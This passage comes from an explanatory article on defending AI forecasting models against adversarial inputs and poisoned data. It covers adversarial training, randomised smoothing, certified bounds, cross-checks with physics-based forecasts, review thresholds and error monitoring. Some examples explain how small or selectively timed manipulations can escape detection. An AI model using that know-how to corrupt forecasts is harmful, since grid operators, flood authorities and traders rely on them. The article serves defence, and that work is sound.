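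Engineers can also delay the use of new data, for example by 30 days, so that others have time to report errors. The delay barely affects a weather model trained on decades of records. But a trading model that normally learns from the last 60 days would have to learn from data 30 to 90 days old, which could be useless in a fast-changing market. The delay helps only if somebody discovers the false data in time.

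### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. Engineers usually start with an ordinary model and repeat three steps:

1. They take a batch of past cases and compute the perturbation that would most increase the model's error on each, usually with PGD.
2. They run the model on the altered inputs and compare its forecasts with the true outcomes.
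3. They adjust the model's parameters to reduce those errors, then compute new perturbations for the adjusted model.

In symbols, they look for the θ that solves

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( F_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

A linear forecaster shows why this can reduce accuracy. If an attacker can change every reading by up to ε, the largest possible error is

|y − F_θ(x)| + ε · Σ|wᵢ|

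where the wᵢ are the weights. Adversarial training therefore favours a smaller sum of absolute weights, the quantity that determined the damage in the example with 10,000 inputs. But a model with smaller weights also responds less to real changes in the readings.

Anand and Pappas also measured what adversarial training did for their state-space forecaster on three other datasets. The table shows the average errors.

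| Data | Clean data: before | Clean data: after | Under attack: before | Under attack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

In road traffic forecasts, the defence reduced the error under attack by 5% but raised the error on clean data by about as much. An attack still multiplied the defended model's error by five. In birth forecasts, the attack had hardly any effect even without the defence.

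After the training, the river flow model was more accurate overall but also more sensitive to attack. The attack added 1.4 to its error before the training and 2.8 after it. The 16% drop in its error under attack, which looks like the best result, came only from the gain in overall accuracy. Some of the improvement may come simply from the extra training time. The results don't include a version trained for the same extra time on clean data, which would have shown how much.

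For the electricity model, Anand and Pappas report an improvement of about 10% in error per unit of perturbation between two versions that had both received adversarial training. The version with the better ratio had the larger error under attack, 225 against 154, because its alarm let through a larger perturbation. They don't report the original model's error under attack, so readers can't tell how much the training helped.

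Attack detectors also raise false alarms. One raised four or five a month for a single electricity customer, which would be about 1,500 a day for 10,000 customers. A higher alarm threshold would reduce this number but let larger attacks go undetected.

### Adding random noise

Randomised smoothing works on a finished model. The forecaster makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and combines the results:

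g(x) = average of F_θ(x + η), with fresh random noise η each time

Smoothing adds random noise to the input readings many times and averages the resulting forecasts. The noise may defeat an attack that depends on an exact pattern of readings. Smoothing does not protect a linear forecaster, because the noise averages out and leaves the attacked forecast unchanged. It helps only where the model responds nonlinearly, for instance where the forecast jumps at a particular value.

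Running a model 100 times instead of once takes 100 times as much computing. A probabilistic forecaster that already makes 100 runs needs little extra computing, because each run can use its own noise.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* tested smoothing on DeepAR with data on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity and other series. Smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and large attacks, but sometimes slightly increased it under small ones. Adding noise to the training data worked better, with lower errors at every attack strength. It also tended to improve forecasts from clean data, perhaps because the noise kept the model from memorising its training examples. Combining the two often gave the best results against large attacks.

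Liu and colleagues compared these methods with adversarial training on a model that forecasts ten related electricity series. As before, the attacker did not alter the target's own history. In their version of adversarial training, a second neural network learns to produce damaging perturbations while the forecaster learns to resist them. The table shows the error of the probabilistic forecast under the stronger of their two attacks.

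| Other series altered | No defence | Noise in training | Noise in training and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| About one | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Up to nine | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

When the attacker altered about one series, every defence was worse than having no defence. Against the largest attack, adversarial training reduced the error by 37%, but the error was still almost three times as high as on clean data. Adversarial training worked far better on road traffic, where the other attack doubled the undefended model's error but raised the adversarially trained model's error by only 7%.

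All three defences lowered the error on clean data in these tests, but this may be because the undefended model was poorly trained. The adversarially trained model had a 17% higher error on clean data than the model trained on noisy traffic data. Adding noise in training is therefore a sensible first defence, since it takes little extra computation and usually improves ordinary forecasts. Adversarial training is worth the additional computation and error mainly where large attacks are plausible.

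None of this shows how to protect time-series foundation models. Zhang and colleagues left defences to future work and expect that balancing robustness against accuracy will be a key difficulty.

### Guarantees and their limits

Smoothing has another advantage, which is that mathematicians can prove a limit on how far an attack can move the forecast. For the smoothed forecaster of Liu and colleagues, the probability that the outcome stays below any given value changes by at most

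(√d / σ) · ‖δ‖

where d is the number of series, σ is the typical size of the noise, and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the guarantee is empty once this expression reaches 1. With ten series, that happens when ‖δ‖ is about a third of σ. If the attacker spreads the changes evenly over 1,000 readings, each needs to be only 1% of the noise level.

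*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) derives a limit for models that output numbers in general. If t is the largest acceptable change in the smoothed output and v is the variance of the outputs across the noisy copies, the model is safe against any perturbation up to a total size of

R = σ · √( ln(1 + t²/v) )

Suppose the noise is 1 °C, the forecasts from the noisy copies typically vary by 0.5 °C, and a forecast change of 0.5 °C is acceptable. R is then 0.83 °C, which covers a change of 0.083 °C at each of 100 stations. Accepting a forecast change of 2 °C, four times as much, only doubles R. More noise also raises R, but it hides real information from the model.

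Guarantees can also take a lot of computing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which is not about forecasting, replaces such a guarantee with a test that needs less computing and wrongly approves at most a chosen share of cases on average. The limit doesn't hold for each type of case. A weather service could meet a 1% limit overall while the test wrongly approved most hurricane forecasts, because hurricanes make up few of its forecasts. The method also needs calibration data from the same distribution as later cases, which is hard to ensure when market or climate conditions change.

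### Checking one forecast against another

A physics-based forecast is a useful check on an AI forecast because the two are unlikely to share every weakness. A study described by Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still ‘outperform AI’ for extreme weather forecasts* also found that physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking weather. So when the two forecasts disagree about a possible record, a forecaster should not simply trust the AI model or average the two.

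Physics-based forecasts need far more computing than AI forecasts, so a service with a small budget might run one only when its AI model predicts an extreme event. This catches false warnings but not suppressed ones, because if an attacker removes a hurricane from the AI forecast, the service never runs the check. The service therefore has to run the physics-based forecast on a fixed schedule, and staff should look into any storm that appears in only one of the two forecasts. ECMWF already runs both kinds of model every day, but a small service might have to use another centre's physics-based forecast.

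The comparison won't reveal false data that have distorted both models' forecasts. To find such data, a service could repeat a forecast without the data from one satellite. If a predicted storm disappears from the new forecast, the prediction depends heavily on that satellite, and someone should examine its readings. This wouldn't prove an attack, because a satellite with accurate readings may be the only one to have detected the storm forming. Repeating the test for each satellite instrument would require some 90 extra forecasts, so the service would probably do so only before major decisions.

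### Limits on automatic action

An operator can limit the damage without knowing whether an attack has occurred. For example, a grid operator's software might accept a demand forecast automatically only if it is within 20% of yesterday's demand at the same hour. This would stop the absurd forecasts that attackers obtained from TimesFM, but not one that is 15% too high. It would also send many legitimate forecasts to a person for review on the first day of a heat wave, when staff are busiest.

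Reviewing forecasts that fall just below a threshold also makes attacks harder. In the earlier flood example, the attacker only had to lower a forecast from 5.2 metres to just under the evacuation limit of 5. If a duty officer reviews every forecast above 4.5 metres, the attacker has to lower it by at least 0.7 metres to avoid review. But the officer would have more forecasts to check, most of them harmless.

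Trading firms can cap order sizes and total daily losses. These caps also limit legitimate profits, so a firm has to decide how much profit to give up.

Human review works best when reviewers see few alarms and have evidence of their own. *Detect, Repair and Audit* also tests a language model that reads a power network's device logs and drafts a report for a human auditor, citing the log entries that support each suspected attack. With a few worked examples in its instructions, the model found 78% of the attack periods in a simulated grid. The reports can save auditors time, but an auditor who reads only them would miss the other 22%, so spot checks of the original logs are still needed.

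### Watching the errors

Once outcomes are known, a forecaster can check whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Suppose demand forecasts are typically off by 5% and an attack raises each one by 2%. After 56 daily forecasts, or about two months, the average error would be three times what chance typically produces.

An attack on selected days takes much longer to find. If a poisoned model forecasts 2% too high only on cold, still evenings, which occur 20 times a year, the same test takes almost three years to detect the error. If the operator averages the errors over all days, it takes about 50 years. Operators should therefore track errors separately for the conditions in which someone could profit most from a wrong forecast. Testing many conditions also produces more false alarms, as the example with 10,000 stations suggests.

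### What weather scientists proposed in July 2026

The scientists Monique Kuglitsch, Jesper Dramsch, Franz Kuglitsch and Andrea Toreti make three proposals in *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), the MIT Technology Review article behind the warning that Omni relayed. Dramsch works on AIFS at ECMWF.

They want weather services to monitor stations continuously and to treat station security as part of quality control. Careful checks of weather records can take hours or days, but forecasts have to go out on time, so they say cleaning these records needs to become much faster. They also want people to keep reviewing doubtful data and forecasts, since it was people who noticed the Paris spikes.

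They also recommend that developers protect data at every stage and use tools that test a model's resistance to attack or show which inputs influenced a forecast. Station operators, national weather services and forecasting centres should report anomalies to one another and to the people who act on the forecast.

The scientists are right that existing checks struggle with small changes at many stations, and sharing reports would help with this. A centre that receives reports of slight oddities from ten operators might recognise a pattern, even though each operator alone may have no reason to act. The proposal for the AI models is the vaguest. It doesn't specify which tools to use or what they would cost, and results in the experiments above varied widely between methods and datasets.

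### Official guidance

In May 2025, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, non-binding guidance on the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends provenance records, digital signatures, hashes, encryption, access controls and regular risk assessments, and discusses poisoned data and gradual changes in the data. The advice suits forecasting models well because it concentrates on data rather than prompts.

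NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In August 2025, it published a concept paper for a series of "control overlays", each of which selects and adjusts controls for one kind of use. One overlay is for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of this overlay for discussion. Organisations can use this early draft for planning, but they cannot be certified against it.

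Under Britain's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, developers should document where their data come from and assess threats such as poisoning. Like the American documents, the code sets no limit on how far an attacker may be able to move a forecast. A weather service or trading firm has to set that limit itself, based on how much harm a wrong forecast would do.
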